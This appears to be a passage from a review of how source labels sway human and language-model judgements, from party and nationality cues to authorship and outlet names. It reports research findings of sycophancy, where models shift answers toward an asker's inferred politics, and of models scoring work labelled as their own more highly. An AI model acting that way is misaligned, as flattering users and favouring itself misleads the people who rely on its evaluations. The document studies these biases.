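A Bayesian reader with a firm opinion would also respond less to a source. Suppose one source has r = 0.8, another has r = 0.2, and a is 0.5 for both. An undecided reader, with h = 0.5, should reach 0.90 after hearing the first source and 0.60 after hearing the second, a gap of 0.30. The gap is 0.01 for a reader who starts at 0.98 and 0.13 for one who starts at 0.02. The larger effect among people without an attitude is therefore compatible with both a mental shortcut and a reasonable use of evidence.

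### The replication record

The best-known attempt to replicate a classic dual-process experiment was part of the 2016 Many Labs 3 project, which repeated a 1983 study by Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris. The original study found that argument strength had more effect on the attitudes of people high in *need for cognition*, meaning people who enjoy thinking. This interaction accounted for 17% of the variation in attitudes that the other effects left unexplained. In the replication, which had 2,365 participants at about 20 sites, strong arguments were still more persuasive than weak ones, but the interaction was practically zero. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

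Petty and Cacioppo pointed to possible weaknesses in the Many Labs 3 procedure, and Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then found the interaction with a revised version. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated the revised study in nine places with 1,219 participants. They found the interaction again, but it accounted for only about 2.4% of the variation on the same measure. They found no reliable evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the one in Many Labs 3.

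So the effect probably exists but is far smaller than the original study suggested. These studies tested whether people who think more respond more to argument quality. They did not vary the source, so they leave open whether people who think less rely more on it. The original experiments on that question had similarly small samples, so they may also have overestimated the effect. In advertising research, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues also used a replication analysis to question the elaboration likelihood model's relevance in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*

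The proposed processes can occur together, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

| Process | Prediction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The source matters more when readers lack motivation or ability to consider the arguments | Moderate. Several classic experiments agree, but the 2010 meta-analysis supports only part of the prediction |
| Bias on careful reading | The source changes readers' thoughts about ambiguous arguments | Limited. The experiments are few, and the thoughts may follow from the attitude |
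| Closer reading | The source changes how well readers distinguish strong from weak arguments | Weak for expertise. Somewhat better when the cue and the message disagree |
| Confidence in one's own thoughts | A credible source strengthens readers' reactions, whether favourable or not | Limited. The effect may depend on whether readers already agree with the message |
| Group identity | Readers consider their own group's arguments more closely, and feeling at one with a source makes it more persuasive | Limited. Mackie and colleagues' experiment supports closer reading, while the results for oneness are inconsistent |
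| Motivated reasoning | Readers trust a source more when it supports a conclusion they want, even if they think carefully | Good evidence that it exists, but little evidence on how much it contributes to ordinary source effects |

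## National and party labels: tests of language models

An author's country or a party's name can change how a language model rates a text, even though the model has no nationality or party. Researchers can predict the direction of the effect in human readers by asking which side they are on. In tests of models, researchers have mostly measured the effect first and then asked which side, if any, it favours.

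### The author's nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model first wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt gave no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the USA, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

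In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90%. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the study, interprets this as a sign that there is no ideological war between models from different countries. But the models were rating statements that they or similar models had written, so the high figure may partly reflect how easy the statements were to agree with. With agreement already so high, the labels could also lower it far more than they could raise it.

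In the preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest fall, 6.2 points across all topics compared with the blind condition. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini, although Mistral's fall was not statistically significant. International relations covers three of the 24 topics but accounts for about half of DeepSeek Reasoner's overall fall. Its average fall on the other 21 topics was between 3 and 4 points.

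The Chinese label did not lower agreement on every topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements under the Chinese label than with unlabelled ones (1.2 points), and slightly less under the American label (1.5 points). Mistral showed the same pattern. The Chinese label had no visible effect on environmental topics. On healthcare, the American label lowered agreement instead, especially in Grok 2. DeepSeek agreed less with statements on media freedom under the Chinese label, but not with statements on health misinformation or the regulation of social media.

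These exceptions make a general bias against Chinese authors less likely. Some of the largest drops in agreement came when a statement contradicted the Chinese government's position. For example, DeepSeek's agreement with a case for Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's view and evaluate the statement from that perspective. Loi also attributes the Taiwan result to how well the position fits its source.

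The 192,000 ratings are far from independent, and any conclusion about which subjects are sensitive rests on only 24 topics.

### The country behind a policy

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, had four more recent models score their approval of two technical proposals from 0 to 100. The proposals were a shared digital platform for customs and a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. Chupilkin told the models that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the proposal. One version of the prompt requested only a number, and another also requested a short justification.

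| Average approval, 0 to 100 | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
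| DeepSeek Chat, number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat, with justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

When the models gave only a number, all except DeepSeek scored the proposals much lower if they were attributed to China or Russia. Asking for a justification reduced this gap in Gemini's scores and created a large one in DeepSeek's. This may help explain why the labels affected DeepSeek's ratings so strongly in Germani and Spitale's study, where the models also had to explain their ratings. DeepSeek Reasoner, the version used in that study, also writes out its reasoning before it answers.

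The experiment had no blind condition, so it could not distinguish a bonus for one supporter from a penalty for another. It used only two proposals, with ten runs for each combination of proposal and supporter.

The effect of the named supporter on Claude Sonnet's scores depended on the proposal. Compared with American support, Chinese support lowered its score by 8 points for the customs platform and about 27 for the cyber platform, while Russian support lowered the scores by 1 point and about 29. This can be reasonable, because a supporter's motives matter more when a proposal involves sharing security information. Gemini's scores are harder to defend this way, because it rated even the customs platform 27.5 points lower with Chinese support and 48.5 points lower with Russian support. Chupilkin accepts that trust between countries can affect whether a policy works, but objects that a model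 may include this judgement without being asked to and without showing how much weight it carries.

### Party names on Austrian manifestos

The closest match between a human party cue experiment and a test of models comes from Austria. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) removed every party reference from 200 manifesto statements on immigration, then randomly inserted one of four party names or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could be attributed to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party.

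Ten coders, people who label texts for research, judged whether each statement took a positive or negative stance on immigration, or was neutral or unclear. Their task was to interpret the statement, whether or not they agreed with it. Seeing the Greens' name made them more likely to label a statement positive, and seeing the Freedom Party's name made them more likely to label it negative. The two moderate parties' names had no detectable effect.

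Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders rely on the party's name when a statement is ambiguous. The evidence for this is limited, because their online appendix shows no statistically significant difference between the effects of party names on ambiguous and clear statements.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled every statement with each of the four party names and with no party name. The researchers repeated this ten times and used the most common answer.

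The table gives the results from the published version, *LLMs as annotators* (2025), as changes in log odds compared with no party name. A positive number means the party name made a more positive label more likely. The margins of error are about ±0.4 for people and ±0.3 for models.

| Party name | Ten human coders | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 1.03 |
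| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 |

All four names shifted the models' labels in the direction expected from each party's position. In the preprint, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points for people and 45.6 points for models. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than they influence people.

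### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

The log odds in the table depend on the random variation in the answers as well as on how strongly the label affects them. Suppose a reader calls a statement positive if her impression of it is above zero. Her impression averages −0.5 without a party name, and the Greens' name raises that average by 1 point. If her impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1, the share of positive answers rises from 31% to 69%. If the standard deviation is only 0.25, the same 1-point increase raises the share from 2% to 98%.

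The human answers came from ten different people, who would often have disagreed even without party names. The models' answers contained much less random variation. Vallejo Vera and Driggers set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero and took a majority vote over ten runs. Single runs, still at temperature zero, led to the same conclusions. At higher temperatures, the party names had broadly similar effects, though the results were less consistent.

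The 45.6-point figure describes a hypothetical statement of average positivity, whose chance of a positive label rises from about 14% to 60%. Many real statements are so clear that a party name hardly affects their label, so over all 200 statements the Greens' name raised the models' share of positive labels by only 13.9 points. A rough calculation from the human study's appendix gives a corresponding rise of about 9 points for people. On this measure the models still reacted more strongly than people, but less than twice as strongly.

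The contrast between people and models over the moderate parties is also uncertain. For the People's Party, the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the effect in models is statistically significant only in analyses that account for differences between statements. The contrast is clearer for the Social Democrats, although greater variation in the human answers could have hidden a modest effect in people.

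Some of the other comparisons have the same problem. When a statement seemed negative without a party name, the models almost always labelled it negative under the Freedom Party's name too, while human coders did so 80% of the time. But each human coder saw only one version of a statement, so some of the remaining 20% may be ordinary disagreement between coders.

### When a party name is fair evidence

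Following the party name can be reasonable in this task. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could mean helping them or deporting them. A reader who knows that the Greens wrote it has good reason to choose the first meaning. Asch made the same argument about Jefferson's and Lenin's names on the remark about rebellion.

A second test supports this explanation. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same party names to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues where the parties had no well-known positions. GPT-3.5 gave more negative labels when any party was named, and GPT-4o gave fewer, but the labels no longer differed systematically between parties. This would be expected if the models used party names to interpret unclear statements, but not if they simply favored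 some parties over others.

The party's name can still undermine the research the labels are meant for. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether the Freedom Party has softened its position on immigration. If the model reads every vague sentence as hostile because the Freedom Party wrote it, the results will reflect the party's old reputation and may miss the change. The model's idea of a party may also be out of date or wrong, and researchers cannot easily check what it learned from its training data. Telling the model to disregard the party did not remove the effect.

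A check on unlabelled texts might not reveal the problem. Vallejo Vera and Driggers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the models agreed with the human coders. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.68 on statements labelled with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 on those labelled with the Freedom Party's.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier and have successors. The study is good evidence that party names affected how those models interpreted political statements, but its figures should not be applied to current models. Chupilkin's results show that political labels still affected some later models, though that study tested a different kind of label and a different judgement.

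### The source and the person asking

A prompt can contain political information about the person asking as well as about the source of a text. For example, the prompt "The Drivers' Association wrote this argument. How strong is it?" labels the source. The prompt "I work for the Drivers' Association. How strong is this argument?" identifies only the user's employer, but it may still change the rating because models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which is known as *sycophancy*.

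In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured how much the asker's identity affects models' answers. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 American opinion survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. They then checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents.

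When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", this share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. An introduction from a progressive Democrat raised the share to between 85% and 93%. This change was smaller partly because the share had less room to rise. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher studying AI, the share stayed within 5 points of its original level.

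Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models adapt to the person they assume is asking, even when the prompt does not say who it is. In a follow-up on 30 of the questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt did not introduce the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. This fell to 19% when the prompt introduced the asker as a conservative Republican.

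The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer from that point of view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect, but doubt that it explains all of it, because the models that leaned furthest left at the start also shifted the most to the right. This is weak evidence, because if all the models end up in a similar place when they write for a Republican, those that start further left have to shift more, whether the cause is instruction-following or sycophancy.

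The asker effect matters for source experiments because information about the source is easy to confuse with information about the asker. A model may infer that someone who submits a Republican senator's speech is a Republican, and rate the speech more highly to match that person's presumed views. The statement "I wrote this argument" identifies the asker as the source. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary the source and the asker independently. People can also adapt to an audience, as in the 1996 experiment with expected discussion partners.

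### What would a model's own side be?

Hanel and colleagues could test whether people favour their own side because their participants had told them which party they supported. For a model, the closest equivalent might be its developer's country, the political group whose opinions its answers resemble, the user's side, or a side that the prompt assigns to it. (It might also favour work labelled as its own, which is a separate question from political loyalty.)

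The evidence that models favor their developer's country is mixed. DeepSeek Reasoner marked down Chinese authors more than any other model tested, and DeepSeek Chat scored Chinese-backed policies lower than Western-backed ones when it had to justify its answer. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, asked models directly for their opinions of world leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher still. The French model Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

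In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked four models to choose between two countries' accounts of historical events. When neither account carried a label, GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time and over the Chinese one 71% of the time. When the prompt correctly named the United States and China, the second figure fell to 14%, and the model usually called both accounts equally correct.

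In the comparison between the United States and China, swapping the country names made the models reject both accounts more often, rather than simply follow the names. The rate rose from 7% to 43% for GPT-4o-mini, from 0% to 67% for the Chinese model Qwen2.5, and from 26% to 76% for Llama 4 Maverick. The models may have detected that the accounts did not match their country labels, although this comparison covered only 14 events.

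If a model's own side is the group whose opinions its answers match, American Democrats would be the obvious candidate for the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested. A test would need to measure whether a Democratic source label raises the model's agreement with a statement, as some tests with partisan organisations try to do. The Austrian study cannot show this, because labelling a Green statement as positive about immigration describes the statement without endorsing it.

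Assigning a model a side has a much more obvious effect. When Salnikov and colleagues told four models "You are a Chinese patriot" and instructed them to answer from the Chinese perspective, all four chose the Chinese account over the American one in at least 93% of cases, compared with 14% to 24% without the instruction. This shows that the models can follow an instruction to take a side, but not that they already favored that side.

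## Human and AI authorship labels: tests of people and models

In experiments that gave people and language models the same texts, both tended to prefer texts labelled "human" to texts labelled "AI", so the results do not support the idea that readers simply favour their own kind. The strength of the models' preference depends on what they have to judge. The labels affected models far more than people in one experiment and far less in another.

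### Choosing between two versions of a story

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, first published in French in 1947, tells the same trivial story about an argument on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Evaluators saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the style. In the labelled conditions, one version was labelled "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The labels were either correct or swapped.

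The 556 human participants made five choices each, all under the same condition. The 13 models, the newest from 2025, went through the same choices three times.

| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The labels had an effect (Cohen's h) of 0.28 on people and 0.70 on models. The effect was larger for each of the 13 models than for people on average, ranging from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the human figure is an average over hundreds of readers with different tastes, and some of them may have been affected as strongly as any model. Each person made only five choices, which is too few to identify such readers.

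Each labelled pair had one human label and one AI label, so the results cannot show whether evaluators rewarded the first or penalised the second. The human label also named a famous author, Queneau. To check whether this mattered, Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The shifts were of similar size. People did not take these extra tests, so Queneau's name may explain part of the effect on them, although 69% said they did not know his book.

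The label effect also appeared when models other than GPT-4 wrote the AI versions. In a follow-up, 14 models each wrote all 30 styles and judged one another's versions against Queneau's. Swapping the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

In the follow-up, each model also had to give a reason for its choice, and Haverals and Martin compared its reasons for the same two passages under true and swapped labels. The choice changed in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. When a model discussed the formal rules of the style both times, its argument switched to favouring the other passage in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

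The Cockney exercise in the first study had one of the largest shifts. Wright's version imitates the accent with heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's relies mostly on slang. Models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs under true labels and in 35 of 39 under swapped labels. One model praised Wright's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent" when the labels were true, and another called her version "nearly incomprehensible" when they were swapped. People's choices shifted by only 11.6 points.

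There is no correct way to write Cockney, but a lipogram must avoid a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's version follows this rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models nevertheless chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labeled and in 23 of 36 when the label credited a human. Among people, the same change of label reduced the share from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the people checked the rule and many of the models did not. Language models of that period were known to be poor at tasks involving individual letters.

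### Rating the logic of a comment

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used a task that evaluators could do from the text alone. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Half of the comments contained a fallacy, an error of reasoning that can make a bad argument look convincing. One commenter argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition.

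Before starting, participants in four of the five groups read one sentence about who had written the comments, such as "All comments are written by a human." The fifth group read nothing about authorship. In reality, people had written every comment with help from AI. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, one at a time, with the same sentence in the prompt. The table gives the average for the three models.

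| Average rating of logic, 1 to 5 | No label | Human | Human with AI assistance | AI with human assistance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, sound comments | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.81 |
| People, comments with a fallacy | 2.40 | 3.35 | 3.37 | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Models, sound comments | 3.38 | 3.39 | 3.30 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Models, comments with a fallacy | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.43 | 2.36 | 2.35 |

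The human label raised people's ratings of fallacious comments by 0.95 points and left their ratings of sound comments almost unchanged. People rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones without a label, but only 0.42 points higher with the human label. The AI label hardly changed ratings compared with no label, so people gave the human label a bonus without penalizing the AI label. In the older persuasion experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, by contrast, people penalized sources of low credibility and gave credible ones almost no bonus.

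The label "human with AI assistance" worked as well as "human", and "AI with human assistance" worked no better than "AI". When asked how they thought the comments had been produced, participants said that "human with AI assistance" meant a person's ideas polished by AI, and that "AI with human assistance" meant an AI's ideas refined by a person. They apparently cared more about whose ideas they were than about who had worked on the wording.

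Nahar and colleagues describe the models as largely stable, and no model's ratings differed reliably between any two labels. But the label had a statistically significant overall effect on the models' ratings. All three models rated sound comments between 0.2 and 0.35 points lower under the AI label than under the human one, and the difference for fallacious comments was smaller but in the same direction. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered ratings slightly and the human label barely raised them. The models therefore showed a weak version of the preference that Haverals and Martin found, as a small penalty for AI.

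### Why the results differ

Model age cannot fully explain the different results of the two experiments. Haverals and Martin's set included models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer models might be less sensitive to labels, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both experiments. Labels affected its choices between story versions more than they affected people's, and its ratings of fallacies much less.

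The form of the answer, a choice or a rating, probably matters more. Suppose a model would rate one passage 6.1 and another 6.0 without labels, and a human label adds 0.2 points to the second. A model that gives ratings will change its score by only 0.2, but a model that has to choose will now pick the second passage every time. Forced choices between texts of similar quality can turn a small preference into a large shift, and Haverals and Martin's models had no overall preference between the two authors without labels. Evaluators in that study also saw the words "human" and "AI" next to each other, whereas each of Nahar and colleagues' prompts contained a single label.

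A third experiment shows that the question also makes a difference. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people without medical training how much they trusted answers to health questions. Health professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o the others, and each answer was labeled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. People's trust averaged 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also gave higher ratings under the human label, and the difference was statistically significant for most of them. The fallacy experiment also used single ratings and included two of the same models.

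Asking evaluators about trust encourages them to consider the source. This is more reasonable for medical advice that a reader cannot check than for a fallacy visible in the comment. The label was a poor guide here, because both people and models rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals' answers, regardless of the label.

It is harder to explain why people reacted so strongly to the labels, since they could judge the comments for themselves. Without a label, they separated sound from fallacious comments more clearly than any of the three models did. They seem to have used this ability less when they saw a human label. Participants who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who took 28 minutes on average. In Sun and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, people looked at the text of an answer more often when it was labeled "AI".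 Both findings suggest that people read more critically when they suspect a machine wrote the text. A model processes the whole comment every time, so it cannot skim, but a label can still influence its verdict.

This explanation is tentative. If participants scrutinised unlabelled comments as closely as AI comments, they must have been on their guard by default, and the experiment did not test why. An increase of almost a full point on a five-point scale is also very large for one sentence about authorship. The difference between the human and AI labels was only 0.13 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so the size of the effect on fallacies needs to be confirmed with other materials.

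### Work labelled as the model's own

None of these labels told a model that it was judging its own work. A model's preference for its own work is hard to measure, because a model that writes well deserves high scores from every judge, including itself. To deal with this, Chae and colleagues had ten models select sentences instead of writing them. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the models then rated one another's selections. Because the sentences came from a shared list, no model could favour its own style.

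Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the other models' selections. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average preference for a model's own selections fell to 0.003 points.

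The labelled test used pairs of selections that the same judge had scored similarly when blind, one its own and one from another model. The judge then rated each selection under the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and who had actually chosen them made no detectable difference. All ten models showed this preference. Compared with no label, six both raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label.

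Depending on the question, the effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how well the ingredients depended on one another. In the repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points out of 10. The models can therefore favour work because it is labelled as theirs, even when they show no preference for it in a blind test.

These experiments did not include a human label for comparison. Chae and colleagues cite other research in which model judges ranked expert labels above human ones, and human labels above AI ones.

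### Product names in filenames

A product name is a less direct label than "your own selection", because the model has to connect the name with itself. In Popov's first experiment, the only label was a filename such as "Document_from_Claude.md". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing of four documents that Popov had written without AI. Each model rated each document 152 times under each of six filenames, which produced 10,944 scores in total.

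His second experiment used 90 texts by AI models, 30 from each of the three companies. The table shows the differences in points on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Comparison | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov's texts: AI name against "Sergey" or no name | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| Popov's texts: own product name against rivals' names | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
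| Popov's texts: largest difference between two filenames on one text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| AI-written texts: AI name against human name | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Texts by the judge's own model family: own product name against rivals' names | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.16 |

On Popov's own texts, whether an AI name was an advantage depended on the model. Only Gemini gave higher scores to texts under its own product name, and only slightly. On the AI-written texts, all three models gave higher scores to files with a human name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. The preference for human authors thus persists in models from late 2026, though a difference this small would rarely matter unless two texts were almost equal.

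Some single documents showed much larger effects than the averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored Popov's answer to an exam question 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but scored his extract from a popular book 0.56 points lower. Using the 90 AI-written texts, Popov estimated that about 64% of the variation due to labels was the same for every text for GPT, compared with 63% for Gemini and only 18% for Claude. Most of the label effect on Claude's scores therefore depended on the text (a source-by-text interaction), and correcting for Claude's average preference would not remove it.

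Three values, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76% of Claude's scores in the first experiment. A different filename changes how often the model gives each of its usual scores, so when the average shifts by 0.1 points, a single rating may stay the same or change by a whole point.

The models showed no consistent preference for their own names, which seems to contradict Chae and colleagues, but the labels were different. A model that favours "your own selection" may not react the same way to a company's product name in a filename. The texts may also matter. Unlike Chae and colleagues' story ingredients, these were complete texts with a recognisable style, so GPT and Gemini may have favoured features of the writing. When the filename gave no author, they scored texts by their own model families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected from the writer's general quality and the judge's strictness. Claude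 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected. Including the correct product name then added almost nothing to GPT's scores and 0.16 points to Gemini's.

### Does an AI label make a message less persuasive?

Ratings of quality and agreement can change separately, so higher quality ratings for text labeled as human-written do not show that an AI label makes text less persuasive. This matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, partly in the hope that people will treat it more critically.

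Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether authorship labels change how persuasive a message is. Each of 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views, and they corrected factual errors in the messages. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

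The messages changed support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made them 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label, with a margin of error from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The effects of the AI label and no label differed by 0.11 points. Participants had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. The labels also made no reliable difference to how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it.

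The experiment provides stronger evidence against a large penalty for the AI label than against a small one. At the edge of the margin of error, the AI label would remove less than a third of the average effect. Among older participants, the AI label reduced persuasion by about 3 points compared with the human label. Both labels described the source as an expert, which may have made the AI-labeled messages more persuasive. People might react differently to a plain "AI-generated" label, and Gallegos and colleagues warn that their results reflect attitudes in 2024.

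*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. According to that summary, AI and human communicators influenced perceptions, attitudes and actual behaviour equally, but AI had less influence on what people said they intended to do. The meta-analysis includes newscasts and live chats, so not all of the experiments tested labels on identical texts.

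Other experiments did find a penalty for AI labels. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell, especially among those who thought they were talking to a person. Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, cite conversational studies in which the label made no significant difference.

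Labels have a clearer effect when the content is an image. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which people saw social media posts with AI-generated images, either with or without a label. The label reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, and willingness to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11. This reaction is sensible because a photograph is evidence that something happened only if a camera recorded it, whereas the reasons in an argument for paying student athletes are the same whether a person or a machine wrote it.

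## Experts, institutions and news outlets: tests of language models

Readers learn little about an author's ability from the label "human" or "AI", but they learn more from the name of a newspaper, journal or university, because it has a reputation. A language model that prefers text from a respected source may therefore be using good evidence, as long as the source deserves its reputation and the text alone is not enough to judge its quality.

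### Journals, shops and news outlets

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six companies, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and small versions of Llama and Qwen. The researchers showed each model a pair of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different source names, and asked it to choose the better one, for instance the story with higher journalistic standards. They paired the sources with one another and calculated how often each won. A source whose name made no difference would win about half of its comparisons.

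They then ranked the sources for each model and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of source pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. The larger models had clear preferences and ranked the sources similarly, while the smallest models barely distinguished between them. Khan and colleagues suggest that the rankings agree because the models learned from much of the same web text. If so, agreement is weak evidence that a ranking is right, since the models could all have learned a source's undeserved reputation from that text.

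The models' preferences depended on the topic. When they picked papers for a seminar, they chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. The electronics chain BestBuy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is sensible, because a source can be reliable on one subject and not on another. But there were odd exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a conference on machine translation.

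As with Queneau's stories, a forced choice between equivalent items can turn a slight preference into a score as high as 96%. Using the source to break a tie is also reasonable if one source is more reliable.

The clearest errors appeared when the researchers replaced the names with credentials. All the models preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. But some models preferred news outlets with more social media followers, and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly and more followers when it chose between stories. It is hard to say which preference is correct, because follower counts are poor evidence of accuracy. The effect of an outlet's age also depended on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. This is more clearly an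 error, because the two wordings contain the same information.

Even the form of a source's name affected how often it was chosen. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its account name, @apfactcheck. A model that does not treat the two names as the same source might also favor an impostor with a convincing name.

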